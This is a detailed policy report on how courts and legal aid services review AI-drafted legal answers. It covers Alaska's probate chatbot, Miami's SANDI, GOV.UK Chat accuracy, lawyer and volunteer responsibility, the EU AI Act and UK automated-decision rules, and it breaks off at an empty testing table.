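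The team suggested that a successful bank could lead to a chatbot for clients with basic legal questions. Clients would then no longer always speak to an adviser, who might notice that an accurate answer does not fit their situation. In AdviceUK's poll of the British public, 81% of adults said that AI cannot replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems. If an AI tool contradicted a free advice service, 47% said they would follow the service and 12% the tool. This trust is a good reason to keep the adviser, but it also means that a client is unlikely to question a wrong answer once an adviser has repeated it.

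### Matching the level of approval to the risk

These proposals amount to different levels of approval for different questions. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts, an American group, distinguishes general supervision from active engagement. Under general supervision, the user makes sure the AI's work is acceptable for its purpose. Active engagement, which the consortium requires for moderate- to high-risk uses, means the user must check facts, revise the output and make the final decision.

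An advice charity could let an adviser use a stored answer for a stable fact, such as which form starts an appeal, once she has confirmed that it applies. If the answer is new but she knows the subject well, she could check the draft against the cited source and approve it herself. A supervisor would review any answer that falls outside the adviser's subjects or depends on an exception. If the client could lose her home, her income or her right to stay in the country, the supervisor should speak to the adviser as well as read the draft, because the draft may omit a relevant fact from the client's account.

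The office should set these levels from its own error rates, and supervisors should still check some of the answers that advisers approve. The office also needs a rule for busy days. If the queue passes a set length, the supervisor could have advisers promise clients a call back and answer those with urgent deadlines first. Without such a rule, the office is likely to class more questions as low-risk when supervisors have the least time to notice mistakes.

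## Court self-help when the litigant cannot check the answer

A Citizens Advice client hears an AI-drafted answer from an adviser, who may notice that it doesn't fit her situation. A self-represented litigant who uses a chatbot on a court's website reads the answer seconds after asking, before any member of staff has seen it, so she is usually the only person who reviews it before she acts on it. Staff can correct the web pages the chatbot draws on and try it out on test questions before release, and they can read transcripts later.

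The litigant is badly placed to check the answer. Even the experienced caseworkers in Los Angeles corrected only about one wrong suggestion in five. Most litigants have never had a case like theirs before, and they may share the tool's mistake. Beagle+, a chatbot about the law of British Columbia, at first repeated the common but false belief that private car sales are always final, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*. A buyer who already believed this would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

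### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. Alaska's court employees already gave free guidance on family law through a telephone helpline, and Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted a low-cost equivalent for probate. She told NBC News (*Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, 2026) that the goal was to replicate what a human facilitator does, so that people could describe their situation and get help with it. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports American state courts, provided the first grant. Tom Martin, a lawyer whose company LawDroid makes legal AI tools, built the chatbot.

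The team planned to take three months but needed well over fifteen, partly because AVA hallucinated. The developers had told it to use only the court's own material, but it went beyond that with every language model they tried. When testers asked where to find legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, which does not exist. Many Alaskans would have spotted that mistake, but far fewer would notice a missing step in the procedure for notifying creditors. Martin spent much of the extra time confining AVA to the relevant court pages.

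Early versions also offered condolences. The team removed them after people who tried those versions said they were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss.

Checking the answers took longest. According to the court managers' podcast Court Leader's Advantage (2026), team members asked AVA 91 questions, recorded each response and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then refined the tool, and the team tested it again. The questions, listed in *AVA Test Questions* (Court Leader's Advantage, 2026), include "How do I sell my dead mom's house?" and "Can I lease my fishing permit through the estate?" Others, such as "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me," fall outside probate, but people will type them anyway.

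Running all 91 questions took more staff time than the court could spare, so after several rounds the team kept a core set. The list that Court Leader's Advantage posted has 16 questions, and the court gave NBC News the same number, but the podcast's page gives 15. Jeannie Sato, who directs the court's access to justice services, said the team kept some questions that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some that people would ask often.

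A short list of questions can miss a lot of problems. A chatbot that gave wrong answers to 5% of questions would have a 44% chance of answering all 16 questions in a random set correctly, but less than a 1% chance with a set of 91. The Alaskan set was harder than a random one because the team chose questions that had caused trouble. But it covers only probate and related matters such as guardianship. It no longer includes the request for representation or the question about the violent husband, so a new version of AVA could start handling them badly and still pass.

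By the end, Marz had lowered the goal, saying the team was no longer confident that a chatbot could work as a facilitator does. Some answers were inaccurate or incomplete, though she thought better models might change that. According to the Alaska Court System's FAQ page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, AVA explains probate procedure and identifies forms, but does not recommend what to do, predict the result of a case or look at completed forms. Every answer links to the court pages it is based on, and the court tells users to check the answer against them.

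The links protect users more on some questions than on others. Someone who asks how to sell her father's car can open the linked page and confirm in a minute that AVA gave her the right form. But if she asks which creditors to pay first and the answer leaves out one kind of debt, she won't discover the omission from the link unless she reads the whole page. If she pays the wrong creditor, she may not get the money back.

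The Alaska Court System released AVA in January 2026 and was still offering it on its self-help pages in May. An unsigned article, Techdatorom's *Alaska court AI chatbot paused after accuracy and privacy issues* (2026), says the court launched the chatbot in November 2025 and switched it off in December. The reported pause is not credible, because neither the court nor any named reporter supports it. The article is dated 3 January, the same day NBC News reported that AVA was due to launch later that month. It also says the court stores no conversations, whereas the court tells users that it keeps transcripts and may review them.

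### Passing the litigant to a person

Some chatbots can bring in staff when they can't handle a conversation. The state trial court in Miami launched one in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. SANDI (Self-Help Assistant Navigator for Digital Interactions) answers questions in English and Spanish, with an initial focus on the family court's self-help programme. It can connect a litigant to a live chat with staff during working hours, and at night it queues her question for the next working day.

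*SANDI* (Sigler, 2023) reports that live chats with the self-help staff fell from about 950 a month to about 55, and presents the 94% drop as proof that people were finding what they needed. Many probably were, but live chats would also fall if people gave up or left believing a wrong answer. Sigler, who handled public relations for the court, gives no figure for accuracy. Nearly 5,000 people used SANDI in January 2023, or about 90 for every live chat. Some only wanted a courtroom's Zoom number. To find out whether the rest got what they needed, the court would have to read a sample of the conversations that ended without a handover.

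A handover also depends on somebody realising that one is needed. The software can detect that it has no answer, and an unhappy user can ask for a person, but a litigant given a confidently worded wrong answer has no reason to ask. A court can partly address this by always referring certain subjects to a person, even when the chatbot could answer. Domestic violence and deadlines within the next few days would be obvious choices.

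Staff should expect requests that they cannot fully meet either. SANDI's developers noticed that users typed out their entire stories, perhaps because the chatbot appears on the screen as a person whose eyes follow the cursor. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) similarly found that many of the questions people put to a legal aid language model sought an opinion on the user's own case. Court staff cannot give that opinion because it would be legal advice, so the most useful thing they can do may be to find the litigant a legal aid office.

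Courts can also protect litigants by giving them less AI. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes the Litigant Portal, which the non-profit Free Law Project is building with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. Users can follow a step-by-step path by pressing buttons, or ask an AI assistant that draws on the same court-provided content. Court experts can read every screen on the button path before anyone uses it, which is impossible for everything the assistant might write. But the buttons help only in situations the court has foreseen. Frank, who watched litigants in all three states, gives the example of someone who arrives with the wrong form, a nearly flat phone and a hearing in twenty minutes.

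### How accurate a public chatbot can be

GOV.UK Chat has better published measurements than either court chatbot. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions in two pilots, and that its accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools scored an answer as accurate only if it met the standards for published government guidance. Many of the answers that failed dealt with only part of the question.

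The chatbot now also responds to 88% of the questions within its scope, partly because it can ask users what they mean. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the questions it answers, about 79 in every 100 people with a suitable question get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12 get none. The 12 know that they still need help, but the 9 have to notice that something is wrong with their answer.

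In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the chatbot useful, but there were only 45 of them, and they could rate only what they noticed. Some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, which the chatbot could not arrange. The government is working on a handover to departmental staff.

Beagle+ scored higher than GOV.UK Chat. Its accuracy rose from 70% with GPT-3.5 to 90% with GPT-4, then to 99% after its developers improved the retrieval, filtered the responses and added legal oversight. The two systems' scores are comparable only if both teams counted partial answers the same way. For a litigant, a partial answer can be as bad as a false one. A tenant who learns how to fill in the response form for an eviction lawsuit, but not when it is due, can still lose by default.

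### Why a tool for tenants became a tool for staff

The Stanford students who worked on reopening evictions wanted to help people in a far worse position than most users of GOV.UK Chat. Some tenants first learn that their landlord has sued them when the sheriff gives notice of the lockout. By then they have lost by default and may have only days to ask the court to reopen the case. There are not enough lawyers to help them, so the partner organisation hoped tenants could use the tool on their own. It would interview the tenant, help her gather documents, draft her sworn declaration and assemble a packet to file with the court.

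The students then tried to make the tool fail. They found that stressed users tended to trust its output because it looked polished, and they came to regard this as a predictable result rather than a rare accident. Hagan and Al Haider give no figures for how often it happened. The reasoning is still sound, because a tenant cannot tell whether a declaration proves what the law requires. Fixed legal templates would keep invented cases out of the packet, but she could still unknowingly leave out the fact that will decide her case.

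The team assumed that the tenant could not check any of the AI's answers, so it redesigned the workflow to change the intended user from the tenant to a trained member of staff. Warning the tenant to check the answers would not have solved the problem, because she does not know how.

### Is an imperfect tool better than nothing?

The students generalized from this, arguing that "better than nothing" is the right standard for measuring a tool's impact but the wrong one for deciding whether to release it. If tenants would otherwise get no help, that is a good reason to build the tool, but it does not justify releasing an unsupervised version when the developers can already predict how it will fail.

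Self-help tools can leave some litigants worse off than no help. National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) describes an Arizona project that involved no AI. Tenants facing eviction received a link to a website where they could look up their case, explore defences and fill in court papers automatically. The link did not improve attendance or results overall, and among Hispanic tenants it raised the likelihood of a writ of restitution, an order to remove the tenant. The researchers suspect that some people who would otherwise have paid or settled fought the case instead, and provoked the landlord without winning. That explanation is speculative, and effects in subgroups are less certain than an overall result. Still, a tenant who does nothing about the lawsuit may be negotiating with her landlord, and a tool can disrupt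 that.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. Complaints whose style suggested AI drafting cited more law than others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. People with weaker cases may be keener to use AI, and some would never have filed without it. So although a polished complaint can still be a weak one, the difference in dismissal rates doesn't show whether AI left these people worse off.

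The case for releasing an AI tool to litigants starts with what they would do without it. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, pointed out in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026) that people who cannot afford a lawyer often face banks, corporate landlords or the government. He argued that if an imperfect tool is the only thing that would let them navigate the case, policymakers should take that into account.

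Many litigants will use a general chatbot even if the court provides its own, and it will probably be less cautious than AVA. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 chatbots on situations from 65 court cases about people who had practised law without a licence. Of the responses, 58.4% contained the kind of advice that courts reserve for lawyers. Newer models gave more of it and referred users to lawyers less often. Four attorneys who read a sample of the conversations found that the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts. Some of the immigration advice could have made migrants more visible to the officials trying to deport them.

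Users may not catch such mistakes. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for a real legal problem, and most did not mention trying to verify the advice. Some of these people may have checked without saying so, and few AI users in JUSTICE's British survey relied on AI alone. But *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that the public already trusts information from language models on subjects including legal matters, and that regular users trust it most.

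A court's own chatbot could therefore help litigants by replacing a worse source of answers. GOV.UK Chat scored higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, and a court tool with a narrow subject might have a similar advantage. It could also draw people away from staff, as SANDI did. As an invented example, suppose 100 litigants have a simple question about procedure. A general chatbot would answer 75% of such questions correctly, staff 95% and the court's chatbot 90%. The mix of people in the table is also invented, and all of them switch to the court's chatbot once it exists.

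| What they would do without the court's chatbot | People | Right answers without it | Wrong answers without it | Right answers with it | Wrong answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a general chatbot | 40 | 30 | 10 | 36 | 4 |
| Ask nobody | 40 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 4 |
| Ask court staff | 20 | 19 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 11 | 90 | 10 |

The court's chatbot produces 41 more right answers and one fewer wrong one, which is a strong argument for release. Suppose that on a harder task the general chatbot is right 50% of the time, the court's chatbot 60% and staff still 95%. Right answers rise from 39 to 60, but wrong ones rise from 21 to 40. The court then has to decide whether helping 21 more people justifies misleading 19 more, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

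On this reasoning, Alaska and the Stanford students could both be right. AVA gives general facts, and a user can check many of them on the linked page. A tenant, however, swears to a declaration under penalty of perjury and may have no time to correct it. The students' principle is sound for declarations but too strict as a rule for all unsupervised tools, since it would also hold back a chatbot that mainly helps people find the right form.

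It also has a drawback that the students' decision does not remove. A tool for staff does not help a tenant who cannot get an appointment before the lockout, and she may well ask a general chatbot instead. An office could reduce this harm by publishing fixed instructions for everyone, such as which form reopens a case and where to file it, and reserving its trained volunteers for the declaration. It should also count the tenants it cannot see in time, because a large number would strengthen the case for letting tenants use more of the tool on their own.

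### An AI-written draft at the counter

Litigants who use general chatbots eventually bring the results to court. Alaska first tried to advise them directly, with a traffic-light guide to safer and riskier uses of AI. In a webinar covered in *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026), Marz explained that the guide failed because the same use could be low-risk in one case and high-risk in another, and because any example of a good prompt made the court seem to endorse a product. After several drafts, the team decided instead to train the people who already talk to litigants, such as clerks, librarians and self-help staff.

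NCSC's *How to talk to your court users about AI* advises the same staff to welcome questions about AI, treat it as one tool among many and explain why legal problems need particular care. They should also tell the litigant about any court rule on using AI, direct her to reliable sources and help her correct a draft as far as their role allows. Marz added that staff should assume good faith, because a flawed filing is often a sincere attempt to comply.

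Suppose a California tenant received eviction papers in person on Monday 7 December 2026. On Tuesday 15 December she brings a chatbot-written letter to the judge into the self-help centre. The letter apologises for missing the five-day deadline, asks for more time and cites a case. The five-day deadline no longer applies, tenants do not usually answer an eviction lawsuit by letter, and the case may not exist.

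The clerk begins by asking the tenant how she used the chatbot and what she told it. Alaska's guidance suggests opening with "Many people are exploring AI tools right now", which acknowledges what the tenant has done without approving or condemning it. The clerk then explains that a chatbot's answer can change with the state, the date and any detail the user leaves out. The clerk opens the court's page, which gives a deadline of ten court days, asks when and how the papers arrived, and shows the tenant how to count. The tenant has until Monday 21 December. If the clerk had just accepted the letter for filing, the tenant might have gone home believing she had already lost.

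Next the clerk gives the tenant form UD-105, the standard answer, and explains that the court also has rules on other kinds of response. If the court requires people to disclose AI use, the clerk tells her so. The clerk shows her how to look up the cited case, or sends her to the law library, but does not discuss whether the case would help her. The clerk also keeps the tenant's papers out of any chatbot the court has not approved, to protect the tenant's privacy and to set an example.

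The tenant then asks whether she should tick the box about repairs. The clerk cannot advise her on that, but gives her the number of the legal aid office and tells her the deadline is six days away. When the tenant returns with the completed form, the clerk checks it for blanks and a signature.

At that point the clerk should make clear that she has checked the form but not the tenant's legal argument. Otherwise the tenant may think the court has approved everything the chatbot wrote, which would give her even less reason to show it to a lawyer.

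## Who is responsible for reviewed AI work

A clerk who tells a tenant that she has checked the form for blanks, but not the legal argument, makes clear what the court is responsible for. Few reviewers have responsibilities that are so clearly defined. A lawyer who approves a bad draft can face professional discipline, but a volunteer who approves the same draft has no licence to lose, and the software vendor's contract may leave all the checking to its customers.

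### Lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which US states adapt into their own binding rules. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its ethics committee explained how the model rules apply to generative AI. A lawyer need not be an expert, but she must have a reasonable understanding of what her tool can and cannot do. How much she must check its output depends on the tool and the task.

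The committee gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts. If she has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, she may not have to read every contract in full. Court filings require more checking. Before submitting one, she has to review the citations and analysis and correct any errors, including a failure to mention a controlling authority.

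Lawyers who manage an office must set clear policies on AI, and those who supervise others must make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow the rules. Under the model rules, a supervising lawyer is also responsible for a non-lawyer's misconduct if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to prevent the harm and did nothing. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes competence, supervision and candour to the court as duties a lawyer cannot delegate, so she remains responsible for work she gives to a paralegal or an AI tool.

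The meaning of "reasonable efforts" is less clear in a busy legal aid office. The Legal Aid Society in New York runs a housing helpline with 15 paralegals and 3 supervising attorneys, who together handled about 17,000 calls in a year. Calls averaged more than 45 minutes, partly because paralegals had to search a 180-page manual or message a supervisor. Columbia law students built the helpline an AI assistant called HANA, which only staff can use. Johnson writes in *Generative Artificial Intelligence with a Human Touch* that keeping staff involved throughout helped the team meet its duty to take "ultimate ownership" of the advice.

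At that volume, each supervising attorney is responsible for nearly 5,700 calls a year. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take her about 470 hours, or roughly 30% of a 1,600-hour working year, and much of that would come out of the time she now spends answering paralegals' questions during calls. The ABA's standard does not require her to review every call. An office could reasonably meet it with training, written limits on what paralegals may tell callers, quick access to a lawyer and regular checks on a sample of calls. But without any of these, it can't rely on the paralegal's presence as proof of supervision.

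### Volunteers and other non-lawyers

A lawyer's supervision improves a volunteer's work and, in the United States, is usually also what makes it legal. A non-lawyer who recommends a defence to a tenant on her own may be practising law illegally, even if the recommendation is right. The ABA's model rules allow a lawyer to delegate work to non-lawyers if she supervises it and remains responsible for it. If the lawyer's approval becomes a formality, the tenant is in effect getting advice from the volunteer and the software alone.

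Some states have loosened these limits. In 2022 the Alaska Supreme Court allowed non-lawyers to give certain kinds of legal help if the state's main legal aid organisation trains and supervises them. In 2024 the South Carolina Supreme Court approved a pilot in which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, trains volunteers to give tenants free, limited advice on eviction cases, such as whether and how to request a hearing.

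Upsolve, a non-profit, wants to train non-lawyers in New York to advise people on answering debt collection lawsuits. It argued that the state's restrictions on non-lawyers giving legal advice violated its right to free speech, and in 2022 a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing them against Upsolve. An appeals court set that order aside in September 2025 and told the judge to reconsider under a test more favourable to the state.

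These reforms change who may lawfully approve an AI-drafted answer without changing who knows enough to check it. A trained housing advocate may know eviction procedure better than a commercial lawyer volunteering for an afternoon. But she may have learned only the few topics the court authorised, while the AI tool can draft fluent answers on topics she hasn't learned. A programme that gives its advocates AI should therefore restrict the tool to the authorised topics.

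In England and Wales, non-lawyers may advise on most subjects, so the law sets no such boundary and the charity has to decide which answers a volunteer may approve.

### Court staff and the people who file

California has the most developed rules for court staff. By early 2025, 38 of its courts were using generative AI or planned to, according to Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025). The state's Judicial Council then adopted rule 10.430, which required every court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025. The rule covers the trial courts, the courts of appeal and the state Supreme Court, according to ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says*.

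The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) counts volunteers and contractors as court staff, so an unpaid helper at a self-help centre must also follow the AI policy. According to Hill's *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (2025), the policy applies to anything staff use AI for, but to judges only for tasks outside deciding cases. A separate standard covers judges' decisions. The council's model policy requires users to review AI content for accuracy, keep confidential information out of public tools and disclose when AI produced a substantial part of something shown to the public.

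A court facilitator who uses AI to explain an eviction form still has to follow her court's policy on legal information, which NCSC calls a safe harbor policy. Checking the draft for accuracy does not permit her to give legal advice. An AI draft can change information into advice without her noticing, for example by turning "these are the defences on the form" into "you should tick the box about repairs". She therefore has to check whether the draft gives advice as well as whether it is accurate.

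Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require anyone who uses generative AI for a filing to check it for errors and hallucinations, and hold "the person who authorizes or uses it" responsible. The rule applies to self-represented litigants as well as lawyers. It may discourage people from filing whatever a chatbot produces, but self-represented litigants often have no means of doing the required check.

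A litigant can even lose the right to appeal because of the court's own mistake. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a federal judge gave a man 17 days to appeal when the statute allowed only 14. He filed on day 16, and the US Supreme Court ruled that he was too late. Other deadlines are more flexible, but a tenant who relies on a wrong date from a court chatbot cannot assume that the court will excuse her late filing.

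### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts enforce the duty to verify mainly by punishing lawyers who cite cases that do not exist. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 federal cases involving AI hallucinations in the first three months of 2026.

The Legal Aid Society represented the tenant in *Idehen v Stoute-Phillip*, a New York City eviction case. Judge Thermos (2025) ordered the landlord's lawyer to pay $1,000 for citing several non-existent cases from an AI research tool, and referred him to the state's disciplinary committee. The lawyer had made matters worse by filing 94 pages of real but irrelevant cases. A reviewer who confirms only that a case exists could also submit irrelevant ones.

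Courts have also begun to hold firms responsible. In one New York case on FindLaw, the judge cited the professional rules on supervision and ordered a firm's managing or supervising attorney to explain why the court should not sanction the firm over alleged false citations. In 2026 another New York court imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and his firm over a brief with invented cases (Loudon, 2026, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*). A federal judge in Maine instead ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a repeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

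Sanctions are a strong incentive to check citations, because a judge or an opponent can easily discover a fake one. They do much less to prevent the errors that most threaten legal aid clients, such as leaving out a defence, because a judge won't sanction an omission the court never heard about. An office that designs its review mainly to avoid sanctions may therefore spend too much of its lawyers' time on citations and too little on what the client said.

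### The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of a high-risk AI system and the organisation using it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A separate provision requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

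These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says that law came into force on 27 July 2026. For the kinds of system that courts and benefits agencies use, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

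The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list:

| Use of AI | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Draft a small-claims decision for a judge | High-risk |
| Recommend whether a court should admit a claim, with court staff reviewing the recommendation | High-risk |
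| Sort incoming claims by type of case | Exempt, as a narrow or preparatory task |
| Answer the public's questions about procedure and deadlines on a court's website | Not high-risk |
| Help a party or their lawyer prepare court documents | Not high-risk as a court use |
| Recommend to a public official whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Summarise medical reports that an official must also review before deciding on a healthcare benefit | Exempt, as a narrow or preparatory task |

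A European version of the Los Angeles tool for default judgments would probably be high-risk, because it helps a court apply legal requirements to the facts of a case. The developer could not avoid that classification by pointing out that staff make the decision, because under the Commission's draft, requiring human involvement is not enough by itself to exempt a system. The human's role can still help show that the system performs only a minor task.

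Legal aid intake is harder to classify. The Act covers AI that assesses people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, but only if a public authority or someone acting on its behalf uses it. The Commission's list of examples does not mention legal aid. A government legal aid board that used AI to screen applicants might be covered, while an independent charity choosing its own clients probably would not. Having the AI tentatively flag applicants instead of rejecting them would make little difference to the board's position, since a tool that flags benefit applications for an official to investigate is high-risk under the draft.

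This classification depends on how close the software is to an official decision, which is a poor guide to how much harm an error can do. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists deadlines among the things a court chatbot can explain without being high-risk, but a tenant who is told the wrong deadline could lose her home.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

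UK law adds safeguards when a decision is solely automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Under the current rules, most of which took effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) points out that many government systems are only partly automated, so whether the safeguards apply often depends on what counts as meaningful.

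The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, proposed criteria for human review in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome before the organisation acts on it. Every decision has to be reviewed this way, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

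The UK rule is stricter than the ABA's approach to contract summaries, under which a lawyer who has tested a tool can check less. The ABA's approach concerns the quality of a lawyer's work, which she can judge across many documents. The UK rule protects each person affected by a decision, and careful review of other people's files doesn't help a rejected applicant.

The ICO found that the same process can give some people a proper review and others only a nominal one. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers who thought their recruitment software only supported decisions. In one example, the software rates job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager reads the green applications properly but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager entered them.

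Legal aid staff could easily fall into the same pattern by merely confirming an intake tool's flags. Applicants the tool marked as probably ineligible would then have had no meaningful review. The ICO says that effects on access to housing and essential services can make a decision significant, so refusing to help someone with an eviction could well qualify.

An office may automate such decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the result and have a person review it. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, that later review is a safeguard, and the decision still counts as automated. But if a decision uses sensitive data such as health information, the law in most cases allows automation only with the person's explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Legal aid applicants often mention a disability or an illness, so human review before the decision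 will usually be simpler.

The draft has a gap that affects intake, because the ICO does not regard software that merely applies a simple rule written by a person as making its own decision. A tool that rejects everyone outside a postcode area might therefore fall outside these provisions. A tool that applies a fixed income limit might too, even if it wrongly counts an abuser's income.

The ICO's guidance is also not final. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a statutory code that courts will have to take into account is expected to take effect no earlier than 2027.

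### The case against relying on oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the policies assume an ability people mostly lack, since the evidence he reviewed showed that people often miss bad recommendations and override good ones. He was more concerned that requiring oversight reassures the public, which lets agencies adopt flawed tools they could not otherwise have defended. When such a tool does harm, he argued, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to stop it.

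Madeleine Elish named this last problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the institution behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a situation they had had little practice handling because of automation. Much of the public account focused on the pilots' errors.

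The caseworkers in Los Angeles corrected only about one in five wrong suggestions, which is good evidence for Green's first claim. His second claim is harder to test, but British justice policy relies on human oversight and fits the pattern he describes. Sargeant found no British study of what happened to people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process.

One reply is that people can oversee AI well under the right conditions. The law students who checked default judgments corrected most of their tool's errors when they could open the page it quoted. This result weakens the claim that people cannot oversee AI, but it supports Green's complaint about the rules, because an office can comply with most of them without finding out whether its own conditions let reviewers catch errors. Neither the ABA's opinion nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

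Another reply is that the law increasingly places duties on institutions. The ABA expects managers to set policies, the EU will require organisations to give overseers training and authority, and the Maine judge ordered new procedures as well as a course for the lawyer. These duties answer Elish's point better than Green's, because they spread the blame more fairly but do not ensure that a check works, even when a firm's written procedures are excellent.

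Green's own proposal is also institutional, and more demanding. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then give the public a chance to review and approve the plan. That is a reasonable burden for a large court. A charity with four advisers could not run a trial, and its clients would go without help while it tried. It could still meet the most important part of Green's demand by testing its reviewers on a few files with known errors before release and telling its funders and clients what it found.

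### Who answers for one wrong defence

Suppose a tenant brings a three-day notice to a California eviction clinic. The notice demands only the rent, but its description of the lease mentions a $75 administrative charge. The AI tool treats the charge as part of the demand and drafts a defence that the landlord asked for too much. A volunteer sees the words "administrative charge" highlighted and approves the draft. The supervising lawyer has 12 minutes for the file and approves it too. Because the defence looks decisive, nobody asks about her broken heating. The tenant signs and files the answer. At trial the judge reads the whole notice, rejects the defence and refuses to let her add a defence about the heating.

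**The volunteer** is responsible to the clinic for doing the check it trained her to do. If the clinic told her to read the paragraph around each quotation and she did not, she made a mistake, and the clinic may need to retrain her. No professional body can discipline her. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally protects unpaid volunteers at non-profits from personal liability for ordinary carelessness, though not for gross negligence. Her position would be worse if she had chosen the defence without a lawyer, because she might then have practised law without authority.

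**The supervising lawyer** answers to her regulator for her own review and for her supervision of the volunteer. If the tenant was her client, she could also face a malpractice claim. She cannot defend herself by showing that the software or the volunteer made the original mistake. A shortage of time explains the error but does not remove her duty, so she should have agreed to approve fewer files. Under ABA guidance from 2018, she must also tell a current client about a serious error, which gives the tenant a chance to seek other advice while an appeal may still be possible.

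**The organisation** is responsible for the conditions in which both reviewers worked. Its managers chose the tool, scheduled 12 minutes a file and decided whether the interview would always include a question about repairs. The law that protects the volunteer does not protect the clinic, which may have to compensate the tenant. The tool may also have misread other notices with similar wording, so the clinic is responsible for finding those tenants' files and correcting any answers that can still be amended, which neither reviewer can do alone.

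**The vendor** is mainly responsible for what it promised. The lawyers' professional rules do not bind it, and its contract may require the customer to verify every output. But its advertising can create obligations that such a clause does not remove. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalized a settlement under which DoNotPay paid $193,000. The company had promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that it never tested whether the output matched a human lawyer's work. The vendor's position would be much the same in Europe, because the European Commission's draft leaves tools for parties and their lawyers outside the high-risk category for courts. The clinic's best protection is its contract, which should require the vendor to keep records, investigate reported errors and warn other customers who use the same feature.

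The tenant has lost her home after signing an answer she could not check. To win a malpractice claim, she would generally have to prove that she would have done better with competent help, and any money would come too late to stop the eviction. Her lawyer would want to know what the tool highlighted, whether the volunteer opened the notice, and how many files the supervisor approved that day. If the clinic kept only the final approval, the volunteer's name may be the only one on record.

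## Testing before release and monitoring in use

The clinic that filed the wrong defence could have found the weakness before it saw any tenants. It could have tested the tool with a practice notice that mentioned a fee without demanding it. It could also have given the notice to a volunteer and a supervising lawyer to see whether either of them read the whole paragraph. An office needs to collect this kind of evidence before release and keep collecting it afterwards, because the law, the model and the volunteers will change.

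### The five gates

The Stanford teaching team gave its students five "gates" for judging whether a tool was ready to pilot. Hagan and Al Haider drew them up after watching the teams and their partner organisations work out what would be good enough and safe enough. Each gate is a question, and each team had to decide what evidence would answer it. An eviction clinic might answer them like this:

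| Gate | Question | Evidence that would pass it |
|---|---|---|
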